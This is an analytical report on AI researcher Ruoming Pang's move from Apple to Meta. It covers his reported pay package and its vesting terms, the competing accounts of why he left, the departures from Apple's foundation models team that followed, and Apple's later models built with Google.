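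Suppose a recruit joins for $40 million in cash and $160 million in shares, which vest in 16 equal quarterly parts over four years. If the share price is $640 on the day of joining, the $160 million buys 250,000 shares, and the recruit gains ownership of 15,625 each quarter. Quarterly vesting is a realistic assumption, since domain-b's *Meta boosts executive pay with stock options as AI talent race intensifies* describes it for the restricted shares that Meta gave its executives in March 2026.

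If the recruit leaves after seven months, two quarters of shares have vested. The recruit keeps those 31,250 shares, worth $20 million at the original price, and loses the other $140 million. Many companies, however, set a one-year waiting period, or "cliff". No shares vest until the first anniversary, when a full year's shares vest together, so a recruit who leaves after seven months gets none.

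| Shares kept after seven months | Price unchanged | Price up 20% | Price down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No waiting period** | $20 million | $24 million | $16 million |
| **One-year waiting period** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The waiting period matters far more here than the share price. A 20% change in the share price changes the result by $4 million, while leaving before a vesting cliff forfeits the whole amount.

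The cash is just as uncertain. Suppose all $40 million is a signing bonus paid on the first day, and the recruit leaves after seven months. If the contract has no repayment clause, the recruit keeps the full amount. If it requires a year's service and repayment in proportion to the months not served, the recruit keeps seven-twelfths, or about $23.3 million. A stricter contract could require the recruit to repay all of it. Depending on these clauses and the share price, a person with a "$200 million package" could leave after seven months with anything from nothing to $64 million before tax, apart from any regular salary. In *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler put the tax rate for a Californian at this level at just over 50%.

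Targets tied to the share price could reduce the sum further. A contract that paid more in its first year would increase it, and Meta reportedly offered some recruits contracts like that.

### Other reported offers

On 10 July, The Decoder's *Apple's AI team faces major departures as Meta recruits key engineers* (2025) placed Pang's package in the middle of Meta's reported offers to top researchers. The highest figure reported at the time was $300 million over four years, which Wired had attributed to unnamed sources. According to Wired, Meta had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff, with more than $100 million and immediate stock vesting in the first year.

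Later reports gave larger figures. Zafar's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1 Billion Offer To Poach Talent* relayed another Wired report, which said that staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had turned down offers of between $200 million and $1 billion. The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* then reported the largest offer, made to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up. With top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance, it could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch refused it but joined Meta later in 2025. The terms he accepted are not public, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*.

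The closest comparison with Pang is Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently helped found a start-up, because he took the job and The New York Times reported his specific package. Zuckerberg first offered him about $125 million over four years, then doubled it to about $250 million, according to the Times story, which appeared in The Star as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) adds that as much as $100 million of it could come in the first year.

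| Recipient | Reported offer | Average per year | First reported by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million over several years | About $50 million if over four years | Bloomberg | Joined |
| Matt Deitke | About $250 million over four years | About $63 million | The New York Times | Joined |
| At least ten OpenAI staff | Up to $300 million over four years | Up to $75 million | Wired | No known acceptances by early July 2025 |
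| Thinking Machines staff | $200 million to $1 billion | Not known | Wired | Refused |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Up to $250 million | The Wall Street Journal | Refused, joined later on undisclosed terms |

The table is not a fair sample of what MSL paid, because reporters write about the most striking offers and the press never gave figures for most of the division's recruits. Pang's offer may have been in the middle of those reported but near the top of all those MSL made.

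The figures for Alexandr Wang, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, a start-up founder who joined MSL with Friedman, are even harder to compare because Meta was buying into businesses as well as hiring people. It took a 49% stake in Wang's company, Scale AI, and agreed to acquire the venture capital firm that Friedman and Gross had founded.

Pang's package far exceeded typical pay for Meta's researchers and for chief executives. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025), an article that Fortune first drafted with generative AI, gives the median pay for Meta's research scientists as around $400,000 a year. At $50 million a year, Pang would have earned about 125 times as much. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the median for chief executives of S&P companies as $17.1 million in 2024. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had been earning just under $24 million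 a year.

Reported pay figures at Meta can also depend on very optimistic assumptions. In March 2026 the company gave several executives awards worth up to $921 million each, including options that pay out in full only if the shares reach $3,727.12, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares were trading at $671.34 the next month, so the price would have to rise more than fivefold. Outlets that repeated the $200 million figure for Pang did not explain whether it was based on the share price when he joined or on Meta meeting its targets. If it was based on the targets, the package was worth less than $200 million on the day he accepted it.

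### The argument over $100 million

Three weeks before the news about Pang, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta was making giant offers to many people at OpenAI, "like $100M signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". Siegler's *$100M AI Signing Bonuses* quotes these words from the recording. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) reported the interview on 17 June, including Altman's remark that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

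Bosworth responded at a staff meeting on 26 June, and a recording or transcript reached The Verge. "Sam is just being dishonest here," he said, according to The Verge's *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*. He said that Altman was implying Meta made such offers to everyone, but that only a very small number of candidates for senior leadership roles got them, and that OpenAI was making those candidates counter-offers. He said of the terms, "It's not [a] sign-on bonus. It's all these different things."

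Bosworth thus disputed the form of the payment and how common it was, but did not give a figure. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports, citing Wired, that he told staff Meta had offered some recruits $100 million in total compensation. His quoted words are less definite. He said that people in a few leadership roles "do command a premium".

The TechCrunch article *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* explained why a package of that size was plausible without a giant bonus. Most of Meta's named officers had been earning between $20 million and nearly $24 million a year, mainly in stock, or almost $100 million over four years. A senior recruit on similar terms could truthfully have a "$100 million offer" while receiving far less than that in cash.

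Siegler compared reports from other news outlets, which had their own sources. The New York Times had reported pay packages of seven to nine figures on 10 June, a week before Altman spoke, so the story did not start with him. The Wall Street Journal reported $100 million packages. The Information, a technology news site, reported eight-figure cash signing bonuses plus eight figures in equity per year. Eight figures means between $10 million and $99 million, so even this account does not support a $100 million bonus, although the total package could easily exceed that amount. One New York Times article stated as fact that signing bonuses topped $100 million, but elsewhere it gave that figure for whole packages.

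After Wired reported the $300 million offers at the start of July, Siegler revised his opinion in Altman's favour, because more than $100 million in the first year, with stock vesting immediately, would be close to a signing bonus in practice. But Wired's source also said that none of the OpenAI staff who had moved to Meta by then had received such an offer. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called such statements false and said the company's pay packages had been "misrepresented all over the place". He later called the description of Tulloch's $1.5 billion offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said any package depended on the stock rising.

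By saying that a package depends on the share price, Stone disputed how certain the money was, but he offered no corrected number for Tulloch. In a July interview with The Information, Zuckerberg said that "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate" but acknowledged "an absolute premium" for the best people. He did not specify which numbers he meant, so his remark neither confirms nor refutes the figure for Pang.

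Altman had reason to exaggerate the offers, because a high number let him portray those who left as mercenaries and could cause resentment among Meta's existing staff, who would compare it with their own pay. Bosworth was speaking to those employees, so he had reason to play the offers down. The evidence supports total packages of $100 million or more for a small group, and Pang's reported terms fit that description. It does not support cash signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman's claim of more than $100 million in pay every year goes beyond even Wired's account, in which only the first year passed that amount.

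### Whether such pay made sense for Meta

The case for paying Pang so much rests partly on how much Meta was spending on hardware. The company planned capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion for 2025, a meaningful part of it for AI, and Fortune puts expected spending for 2026 at $115 billion to $135 billion. Paying Pang $50 million a year would add less than 0.1% to the 2025 total. A leader who prevents a few wasted training runs could save Meta more than that salary.

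Avi Goldfarb, who studies AI at the University of Toronto's business school, made a similar argument based on Meta's profits, which were $62.4 billion in 2024. He told The Washington Post that a person who could increase that by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. A 10% increase is $6.24 billion a year, so even a 1% chance that Pang would produce it was worth about $62 million a year to Meta, more than the $50 million he might cost.

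The result depends on the assumed chance, which nobody can measure. If that chance is one in a thousand, the expected gain falls to about $6 million and the same hire looks like a large loss. Goldfarb concluded that it was "not obvious that they're being over- or underpaid", because nobody knew how much AI would change Meta's business. He also doubted that AI is a market with a single winner. If it isn't, being slightly ahead of competitors is worth less.

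A well-known recruit may attract others. Amy Anton, who recruits AI specialists for the investment firm Lightspeed and previously did so for Google DeepMind, compared such a hire to a football team's star quarterback. Pang's case offers some support for this. The Decoder reported on 18 July that Mark Lee and Tom Gunter, two of his close colleagues from Apple, were also joining Meta. But the report does not establish that either came because of Pang, and Meta was offering high pay to many people.

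Anton also saw risks, saying that a team needs to work well together and "it's not great to just have a trophy case of researchers". Existing staff may feel undervalued and leave if newcomers are paid far more. Meta would then have to replace them or raise their pay, adding costs beyond the $200 million.

According to an industry source in The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers were "post-money", meaning that they could afford to retire and would only work for leaders whose vision they believed in. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Meta had approached half of his direct reports and all of them had turned it down. Chen was defending his own company's ability to keep people, but the refusals at Thinking Machines are consistent with his account. If the people most committed to their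 work refuse, high offers will tend to attract those who are more open to moving, and who may therefore move again.

Meta's bidding also raised pay for other researchers. Chen told staff that OpenAI was "recalibrating" compensation in response. Meta's competitors had to pay more to keep people, and Meta's next recruits became more expensive too.

Meta did not explain what it valued in Pang. The German technology site heise online remarked in *Apple AI expert poached* that Apple was not considered a leader in AI and that Pang's models were said to be inferior to Meta's own. In Apple's tests, its server model trailed Meta's Llama 4 Scout on all three benchmarks, so Pang was an odd choice if Meta was paying for the best model. His experience would have been more valuable for building the software and teams behind large training runs, since the papers on AXLearn and the parallel-track design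 show that Apple's group did that work well.

Paying mostly in shares reduced Meta's risk, because a recruit who left early would forfeit the unvested part. But it is a weak way to make people stay, because a competitor that wants them badly enough can compensate them for the shares they give up, as Meta reportedly did for its own recruits.

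## What insiders said about why Pang left

Pang has given no public reason for leaving Apple, and he did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on 7 July 2025. Everything published about his motives comes from other people, nearly all unnamed. They can describe conditions on Apple's foundation models team, but Pang's own actions before and after the move are better evidence of what he wanted.

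### Money

Pay is the simplest explanation. Gurman reported that Meta was offering top engineers far more than Apple paid for similar work, and Apple did not try to match Pang's reported package. A week before the news about Pang, 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025) relayed another Gurman report that companies such as Meta and OpenAI were paying up to $40 million a year.

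Aaron Sines of the recruiting firm Razoroo told the Financial Times that only one or two thousand people in the world had real experience developing foundation models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Real AI Crisis Isn't Siri, But the Talent It's Losing* (2025). The figure is a guess, and recruiters benefit when candidates seem scarce.

Apple did bargain over pay in other cases. In June 2025, the engineers behind MLX, its open-source software for developing machine-learning models on Apple chips, threatened to leave but stayed for the time being after Apple made counter-offers, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted in iDownloadBlog's *OpenAI or Anthropic could rescue Siri, proving Apple’s incompetence in AI*. After Pang left, Apple also gave his former colleagues small raises, whether or not they had threatened to leave, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Star as *Apple loses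 fourth AI Researcher in a month to Meta’s superintelligence team* (2025).

Matching Pang's offer would have meant paying him more than nearly all of Apple's leaders. In January 2026 The Information reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, had "chafed" at the idea of paying AI recruits more than Apple's executives, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi rejected feature that would use AI*. But Pang did not work under Federighi in July 2025, and nobody has reported that Federighi had a say in Pang's pay.

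The Financial Times named nine people who left Apple's AI staff in the first seven months of 2025. Five of them, including Pang, went to Meta, two went to OpenAI, one to the language-model company Cohere and one to an unannounced start-up. The last two probably took less guaranteed pay than Meta was offering its recruits, which is weak evidence that money was not the only reason people left Apple. But nobody has reported their terms or whether Meta wanted them, and start-up shares can become very valuable. This evidence also concerns Pang's colleagues more than Pang himself.

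Pang's own exit from Meta after about seven months is more relevant, because someone who had moved only for the reported sum would have had good reason to stay until more of the shares vested, unless OpenAI made up for what he lost.

### The refused open-source release

Aaron Tilley and Wayne Ma of The Information argued that money was only part of the reason Apple was losing researchers. They reported that earlier in 2025 Pang's team had wanted to release several of its models as open source. A release would have shown how far Apple had come, and outside researchers could have helped improve the models. It would also have exposed how much worse the models became when Apple shrank them to fit on iPhones. Tilley and Ma called the drop in quality dramatic compared with the versions for more powerful PCs and data centres.

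Federighi opposed releasing Apple's models as open source. Two people with knowledge of the matter said he told Pang in an email that other companies already offered plenty of open-source models to encourage research. The people also said a release would have shown Apple's models performing worse than some from Alibaba and Google. Federighi was more worried that the public would think Apple was making too many compromises to run AI on the phone.

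Each side had a reasonable case. Researchers build their reputations on work that others can examine and use, and a public release might also have helped a company with a weak reputation in AI to hire. Federighi was responsible for software that Apple promoted largely on privacy, and running models on the device was central to that privacy. After a release, anyone could have compared the phone model with its larger versions and measured how much quality was lost by running on the device.

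Apple soon published some of those numbers in its 2025 technical report. Compression alone lowered the on-device model's score on the MMLU test by only about three points, but the compressed on-device model scored about 15 points below the compressed server model. The Information's sources may have been referring to the larger gap, or to internal tests that Apple has not published.

From June, app developers could also send prompts to the on-device model and judge its answers, so Federighi's refusal did not completely hide it.

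In the passage that other outlets summarised, Federighi worried about what the public would believe but did not say that the public would be right. Their summaries made his position sound more like an admission. 9to5Mac wrote in *Apple almost open-sourced its AI models, here’s why it didn’t* that researchers thought the on-device approach was holding the models back and that Federighi had "said as much" to Pang. heise online added in *Apple wanted to make basic AI models open source* that even he seemed to doubt whether the approach would work in the long term.

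This explanation fits Pang's choice of Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, but it fits his move to OpenAI poorly, since OpenAI keeps its leading models closed. The Information's two sources described an argument that Pang's side lost, but the published passage does not quote them as saying he left because of it.

### The study of outside models for Siri

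On 30 June, the day Zuckerberg announced MSL to his staff, Bloomberg reported that Apple might run the new Siri on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI instead of its own. Apple had asked both companies to train versions it could test on its cloud servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025).

Federighi and Mike Rockwell had started the project after they took over Siri. Apple tested Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Apple weighs abandoning its own AI for Siri*. After several rounds of testing, Rockwell and other executives judged Claude the most promising. Adrian Perica, Apple's vice president of corporate development, then opened talks with Anthropic, which wanted several billion dollars a year, rising sharply over time. They disagreed over the price, so Apple also considered OpenAI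 and others.

Apple was still developing what staff called LLM Siri, a version of the assistant based on its own models, and had approved a multibillion-dollar budget for running those models in the cloud in 2026. Smaller features such as e-mail summaries would stay on the device. But Siri was the product in which success would have mattered most to Pang's team, and the executives choosing its model were the same ones who had looked for alternatives to Apple's own.

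The Decoder reported that members of the team took the project as a sign that Apple lacked confidence in their work, and that they considered leaving for competitors that paid more. According to 9to5Mac, some felt that Apple was making them scapegoats for its slow progress in AI. At the end of July, Bloomberg's sources said that the uncertainty had hurt morale and "helped fuel the attrition", The Star reported. They also said that some Apple executives saw the company's own models as an obstacle to catching up.

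These fears proved well founded, as Apple had chosen Gemini by January 2026. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence will see sweeping changes as Craig Federighi takes control* cites a report that month by The Information that Federighi had pushed for an outside model because he believed Apple's could not compete with Google's.

It is harder to tell whether the project influenced Pang, because nobody has reported when he learned of it or when he began talking to Meta. The Information reported that Apple's AI researchers were surprised by the news that Apple was considering outside models. If Pang was among them, he learned of it about a week before Bloomberg reported his exit, when he was probably already negotiating with Meta. As head of the team, he may well have known earlier. Gurman wrote on 7 July that discussions of outside models had soured morale "in recent weeks", so at least some of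 the team knew before the story came out.

Apple's AI staff were unhappy well before June. In April, 9to5Mac relayed a report by Ma that Federighi had begun letting engineers working on Siri use other companies' open-source models, although Apple had previously told them to build only on its own. In May, Bloomberg quoted a member of the AI team as saying "This is a crisis", according to heise online's *AI and Siri problems*. Another employee compared the situation to a ship that had been sinking for a long time. The Information reported that Apple's researchers had heard only praise for their work until the company announced that the new Siri features would be late.

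If doubts about Apple's own models drove people away, more should have left once Apple chose an outside supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026) did report at least four more departures by 30 January, but competitors were still offering high pay, which would also explain them.

The choice of a model for Siri was part of a wider disagreement over what Apple should build. Tom's Guide's *'Earthquake inside Apple'*, which draws on The Information, describes friction between a research-led team and product-focused executives. It reports that insiders did not know whether Apple wanted to compete with models like GPT-4 or make narrower tools suited to its hardware. Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, had told Tom's Guide after the June developers' conference that Apple did not want to make a chatbot. Their interview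 is among the few on-the-record sources here.

A wish to work on the largest models would explain Pang's moves to Meta and OpenAI, which both aimed to build frontier models. Apple Intelligence relied mostly on the small phone model, and Bloomberg put Apple's cloud model at around 150 billion parameters, while competitors were running models with more than a trillion. This motive is an inference from where Pang went, and no source has attributed it to him.

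### The 36Kr account of secrecy

The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr published the most detailed but least reliable explanation. The English version, KrASIA's *Trapped by silence*, describes a gifted team that Apple did not allow to show its work. A source close to Apple told 36Kr that Federighi allowed AI research to be published only when it shipped with a product, and that even then the product often contained a reduced version of what the engineers had built. The source said Federighi would rather hear that Apple was "bad at AI" than that it "builds bad AI services".

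36Kr also reported that Pang appealed to Federighi for permission to release the team's results. Pang's managers, Daphne Luong and John Giannandrea, did not respond, according to e-mails that 36Kr's sources had reviewed. In another e-mail, Federighi reportedly acknowledged to Pang that Apple was forcing huge compromises on the models to run them on its own hardware. 36Kr did not claim to have seen the e-mails itself.

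The article contains several mistakes. It describes the $200 million as annual pay, but Bloomberg reported it as a total over several years. It dates Apple Intelligence to 2023, a year before Apple announced it. It also says Apple briefly considered outside models and then decided to "double down" on its own, but Bloomberg's sources said at the end of July that Apple had not made a final decision, and Apple later chose Gemini.

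The date of Pang's last appeal is a bigger problem for the argument. 36Kr places it on 12 July, "just before his departure", but Bloomberg had reported on 7 July that he was leaving for Meta. He may still have been working at Apple on the 12th, and might well have tried once more to get his team's work published, but a refusal then could not have caused a decision he had already made. If 36Kr got the date wrong, the refusal might have come early enough to influence his decision, but then the article is unreliable on the point most important to the argument.

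Apple had already published the 2024 report and the AXLearn code, and the 2025 report went into considerable detail, so 36Kr was also wrong to write that the team's work "never saw the light of day". The 2025 report disclosed, for example, that the team raised the share of multilingual text from 8% to 30% in a later stage of training, and it gave the proportions of text and image data used to teach the models to handle pictures.

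The source's narrower claim, that research had to ship with a product, is better supported. Both technical reports described models that Apple had already announced as part of its products. Neither described any larger model that Apple might have trained and set aside. Pang's team could therefore publish a good deal, but mostly on Apple's schedule and about models Apple chose to put in its products.

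36Kr cited a source who said that the team had been training large models since early 2023, and that some of the unseen models had "hundreds of billions of parameters" and abilities close to DeepSeek's. The article does not name the DeepSeek model or any test, so it is unclear what "close" means.

Public evidence supports only part of this. Apple's AXLearn paper describes a production model with 150 billion parameters, which matches Bloomberg's figure for the cloud model, but nobody has documented a larger one. The server model trailed its rivals in Apple's own benchmarks, and Heise online cited internal data, reported by Bloomberg, that put Apple's technology years behind its competitors'. An unreleased model could have been much better than the one Apple shipped, and could even have rivalled DeepSeek's and still lost to Claude in the tests for Siri. But Apple would then have been holding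 back a far stronger model while it negotiated to pay Anthropic billions of dollars a year. That would be possible if the model was too slow or expensive to run on Apple's servers, and 36Kr did stress the limits of Apple's chips.

Apple's rules on publishing did not stop one of Pang's colleagues, Zirui Wang, from returning to the company, which complicates the idea that secrecy drove researchers out. Wang helped build the first version of Apple's models, left in 2024 for Elon Musk's company xAI and then came back, according to 36Kr. By January 2026 he had left again.

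### Who the sources were and how Apple responded

Dozens of articles repeat these explanations, but they draw on little original reporting. The accounts of the pay and the Siri project come mainly from Gurman and his colleagues at Bloomberg. The account of the refused release comes from The Information, which cited two people. 9to5Mac, iDownloadBlog, The Decoder, heise online and Tom's Guide mostly relayed Bloomberg's or The Information's reporting and added no sources of their own on Pang's motives.

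36Kr's account overlaps with The Information's. Both describe an e-mail from Federighi to Pang about the team's models and the compromises of running them on Apple's devices. Few people would have seen such an e-mail, so the two outlets may have spoken to the same people or to people who had heard the story from them. Neither article counts as independent confirmation of the other. Much of what they report also reflects Pang's side of the argument, and Federighi's reasons come second-hand.

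Bloomberg's reporting on Siri seems to draw on a wider group of sources, since it covers the executives' tests, the price talks with Anthropic and the mood on the team. The evidence for the project is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular effect it had on Pang.

Apple did not immediately respond to Bloomberg on 7 July and declined to comment at the end of the month. Accounts of what it told its staff also come only from unnamed sources. According to The Star, executives assured the remaining engineers that their work was still important and that Apple was committed to developing its own models. The Information reported that Apple had also told them it was "reevaluating" their pay. Those statements addressed two of the complaints, pay and the fear that Apple would drop the team's models. None of the reports mentions an offer to let the team release more of its work.

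## What followed at Apple

After Pang left, Apple assured the remaining engineers that it would keep developing its own models, and it did. By the end of January 2026, however, at least ten members of the foundation models team, including Pang, had left, and Apple had agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini.

### Pang's successor

Zhifeng Chen, who had worked with Pang on Zanzibar at Google, took over the team in July 2025. Most of the roughly 100 engineers had reported directly to Pang, but Gurman wrote that they would report to several managers under Chen. People close to the team named Chong Wang, Zirui Wang, Chung-Cheng Chiu and Guoli Yin as possible managers.

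Four managers would have had about 25 engineers each. That is still a large group, but nobody can closely supervise 100 people, and a team with so few managers has no one ready to take over when its leader leaves. The new structure relied instead on a few senior researchers, whom Apple's competitors also wanted. One of the four, Zirui Wang, had left by the end of January.

Gurman's sources expected more exits from the start. Several engineers had told colleagues that they planned to leave soon, for Meta or elsewhere.

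### Who left

Most of the names of researchers who left Apple come from Bloomberg. The Japan Times carried its report on Bowen Zhang, who worked on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The Financial Times added Brandon McKinzie and Dian Ang Yap in August, according to 9to5Mac's *Senior AI researchers desert Apple amid 'a crisis of confidence'*. Bloomberg named three more in early September, in a report that the Indian business site Storyboard18 summarised in *Apple's four senior AI researchers quit, defect to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025).

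The last four come from the January story in Bloomberg Government. It calls them AI researchers without specifying their teams, but Zirui Wang was certainly on the foundation models team. MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026), a longer summary of the same story, says where the other three went but not where Wang went.

| Name | When | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Gunter | June 2025 | Meta (MSL) |
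| Ruoming Pang | July 2025 | Meta (MSL) |
| Mark Lee | July 2025 | Meta (MSL) |
| Bowen Zhang | Late July 2025 | Meta (MSL) |
| Brandon McKinzie | By August 2025 | OpenAI |
| Dian Ang Yap | By August 2025 | OpenAI |
| John Peebles | By early September 2025 | OpenAI |
| Nan Du | By early September 2025 | OpenAI |
| Zhao Meng | By early September 2025 | Anthropic |
| Zirui Wang | By 30 January 2026 | Not reported |
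| Yinfei Yang (team not stated) | By 30 January 2026 | Own start-up |
| Haoxuan You (team not stated) | By 30 January 2026 | Meta (MSL) |
| Bailin Wang (team not stated) | By 30 January 2026 | Meta (recommendations) |

Gunter left Apple before Pang, so Pang's exit cannot explain Gunter's. According to AppleInsider, Gunter's exit was first reported on 30 June, and his move to MSL was confirmed on 17 July. He may have agreed terms with Meta before Pang did, or only after Pang moved.

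Lee and Zhang went to Meta, but the next five people in the table went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests that Pang was not drawing most of the later leavers after him. Aaron Sines, the recruiter the Financial Times interviewed, explained the departures differently, saying that Pang's exit had signalled "a crisis of confidence" and that his own clients now saw Apple as "open season". Sines's firm earns money when people change jobs, but the spread of destinations fits his explanation.

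The same lists often include several departures from other parts of Apple. Fortune's *Apple is experiencing its biggest leadership shake-up since Steve Jobs died* (Smith, 2025) mentions two of these people, Ke Yang and Jian Zhang. Storyboard18 counts Zhang, a roboticist, among the "four senior AI researchers" in its headline. Liutong Zhou appears in heise's *Apple's AI team loses even more employees*.

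| Name | Work at Apple | When | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario Srouji | Robotics | Earlier in 2025 | Archer Aviation |
| Liutong Zhou | Machine learning | By August 2025 | Cohere |
| Jian Zhang | Robotics | By early September 2025 | Meta |
| Ke Yang | Web search for Siri | 2025 | Meta |
| Stuart Bowers | Siri | By 30 January 2026 | Google DeepMind |

In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets and luring staff away with high pay. Sun Media's *OpenAI與蘋果人才爭奪戰開打 矽谷面臨全球AI新挑戰* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, says more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. The report does not link the dispute to the four foundation-model researchers who joined OpenAI, or to anyone else who worked on Apple's models.

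### How much of the team Apple lost

The Financial Times and Bloomberg published different counts that summer because they were counting different groups. The Financial Times counted around a dozen people who had left Apple's AI staff for competitors since about the start of 2025. Bloomberg counted about ten from the foundation models team alone "in recent weeks", according to Storyboard18's summary of 4 September. The first table lists nine names up to that date, which is close to Bloomberg's figure.

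heise concluded from the Financial Times story that Apple's losses had tripled, from four people to twelve. But the four had all gone from one team to one company within about a month. The dozen included people from other teams, such as Zhou, and some who had left much earlier in the year.

The share of the team that ten people represent is less clear. Gurman put the team's size at roughly 100 on 7 July, but three weeks later another Bloomberg story put it at "several dozen" engineers and researchers in California and New York. Nobody reported a mass exit in between. The second figure may have left out some kinds of staff, or the reporters may have used "several dozen" loosely for a number not far below 100.

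The table below uses 36 and 60 as possible values for "several dozen" people. The second row adds the four departures in January 2026 to Bloomberg's count of ten, on the assumption that all four people came from the team.

| People lost | Team of 100 | Team of 60 | Team of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, by early September 2025 | 10% | 17% | 28% |
| 14, by the end of January 2026 | 14% | 23% | 39% |

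Apple therefore lost between a tenth and about two-fifths of the team in seven months. The lower half of that range is more likely because Gurman's figure is more exact. The range doesn't account for new hires. AppleInsider assumed that Apple was trying to fill the gaps, but no one has reported how many people it hired.

Apple lost more experience than the percentages show. Its 2024 technical report listed Gunter, Zirui Wang, Chong Wang and Pang separately at the top. At least three of the four had left by the end of January, as had Lee, a first author of the AXLearn paper.

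Pang had led a team of about 100 at Apple. Smith wrote in Fortune on 5 December 2025 that he "took about 100 engineers with him" to Meta, and Fortune (2025) repeated the claim three days later as "approximately 100 engineers". The claim is wrong, and someone evidently confused the people Pang managed with the people who followed him. If they had all gone, Chen would have had no team to run, and Bloomberg would not have counted only about ten exits two months later.

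### Giannandrea's exit and the agreement with Google

Tim Cook told an all-hands meeting around the start of August 2025 that Apple needed a "win" in AI, heise reported. That autumn Craig Federighi, the software chief, addressed Apple's software and AI teams together. He welcomed closer cooperation but indicated that he was unhappy with the pace of progress, and some members of the foundation models team took this as criticism of their work, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026).

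On 1 December Apple (2025) announced that John Giannandrea was stepping down as head of AI and would advise the company until he retired in spring 2026. Amar Subramanya became vice president of AI, in charge of the foundation models, machine-learning research and AI safety. He came from Microsoft and had earlier spent 16 years at Google, where he was head of engineering for the Gemini Assistant. Apple did not mention Chen or say who would run the models team day to day.

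Subramanya reports to Federighi, who already controlled Siri. Federighi could now settle disputes between the people who built Apple's models and those who chose the model for Siri, but the model team no longer had its own representative among Apple's top executives. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to executives Sabih Khan and Eddy Cue.

The decision on outside models became public six weeks later, on 12 January 2026, when Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement (Google, 2026). Apple would base its next generation of foundation models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology, and use those models for Apple Intelligence and a more personalised Siri. The companies said Apple had decided "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its models. Apple Intelligence would still run on Apple's devices and in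 Private Cloud Compute.

Apple and Google did not disclose the price of their AI deal. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites the outlet's late-2025 report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Anthropic had reportedly wanted several times as much, which may be why Apple passed over Claude, its executives' early favourite.

### The models Apple announced in 2026

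Apple presented the results on 8 June 2026 at its developers' conference. Its main press release, *WWDC26* (2026), introduced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, without mentioning Google. A technical post by Apple, however, describes a third generation of five foundation models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

| Model | Where it runs | Purpose or design |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Dense model with 3 billion parameters |
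| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more powerful devices | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | General server model |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that require using software tools |

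Much of the engineering from Pang's time is still in use. AFM 3 Cloud uses a refined version of the 2025 parallel-track design, and Apple again simulated low-precision weights during training so that it could compress the models. It trained them on Google's TPUs, as before, but on a newer generation and at a larger scale.

The most original model is Core Advanced. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router may pick different experts for every token, so all of them have to be in working memory. At 2 bits each, 20 billion parameters take up 5 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone that also has to run apps. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, where a phone stores its photos and apps, and copies only some of the experts into working memory.

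Flash storage is too slow for the phone to fetch new experts for each token. A small part of the model therefore processes the prompt first and selects a set of experts, then revises the selection from time to time while the model generates its answer. The experts that every request uses stay loaded. This method builds on Instruction-Following Pruning, a technique that Apple researchers developed.

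In October the engineer Julien Simon tested Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro, measuring its memory, storage and power use without opening the model's files. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that the model and its safety filters held 2.0 gibibytes of memory shortly after a long request, compared with about 15 for an open model of the same class. On a set of math problems, Core Advanced used roughly one-third as much energy as the best open model but finished last of the four models tested. Apple's developer guide advises against using it for basic math, code or logical reasoning. The file that stores the parameters is 4.95 gigabytes, or about 2 bits per parameter, the same compression as the 2025 on-device model.

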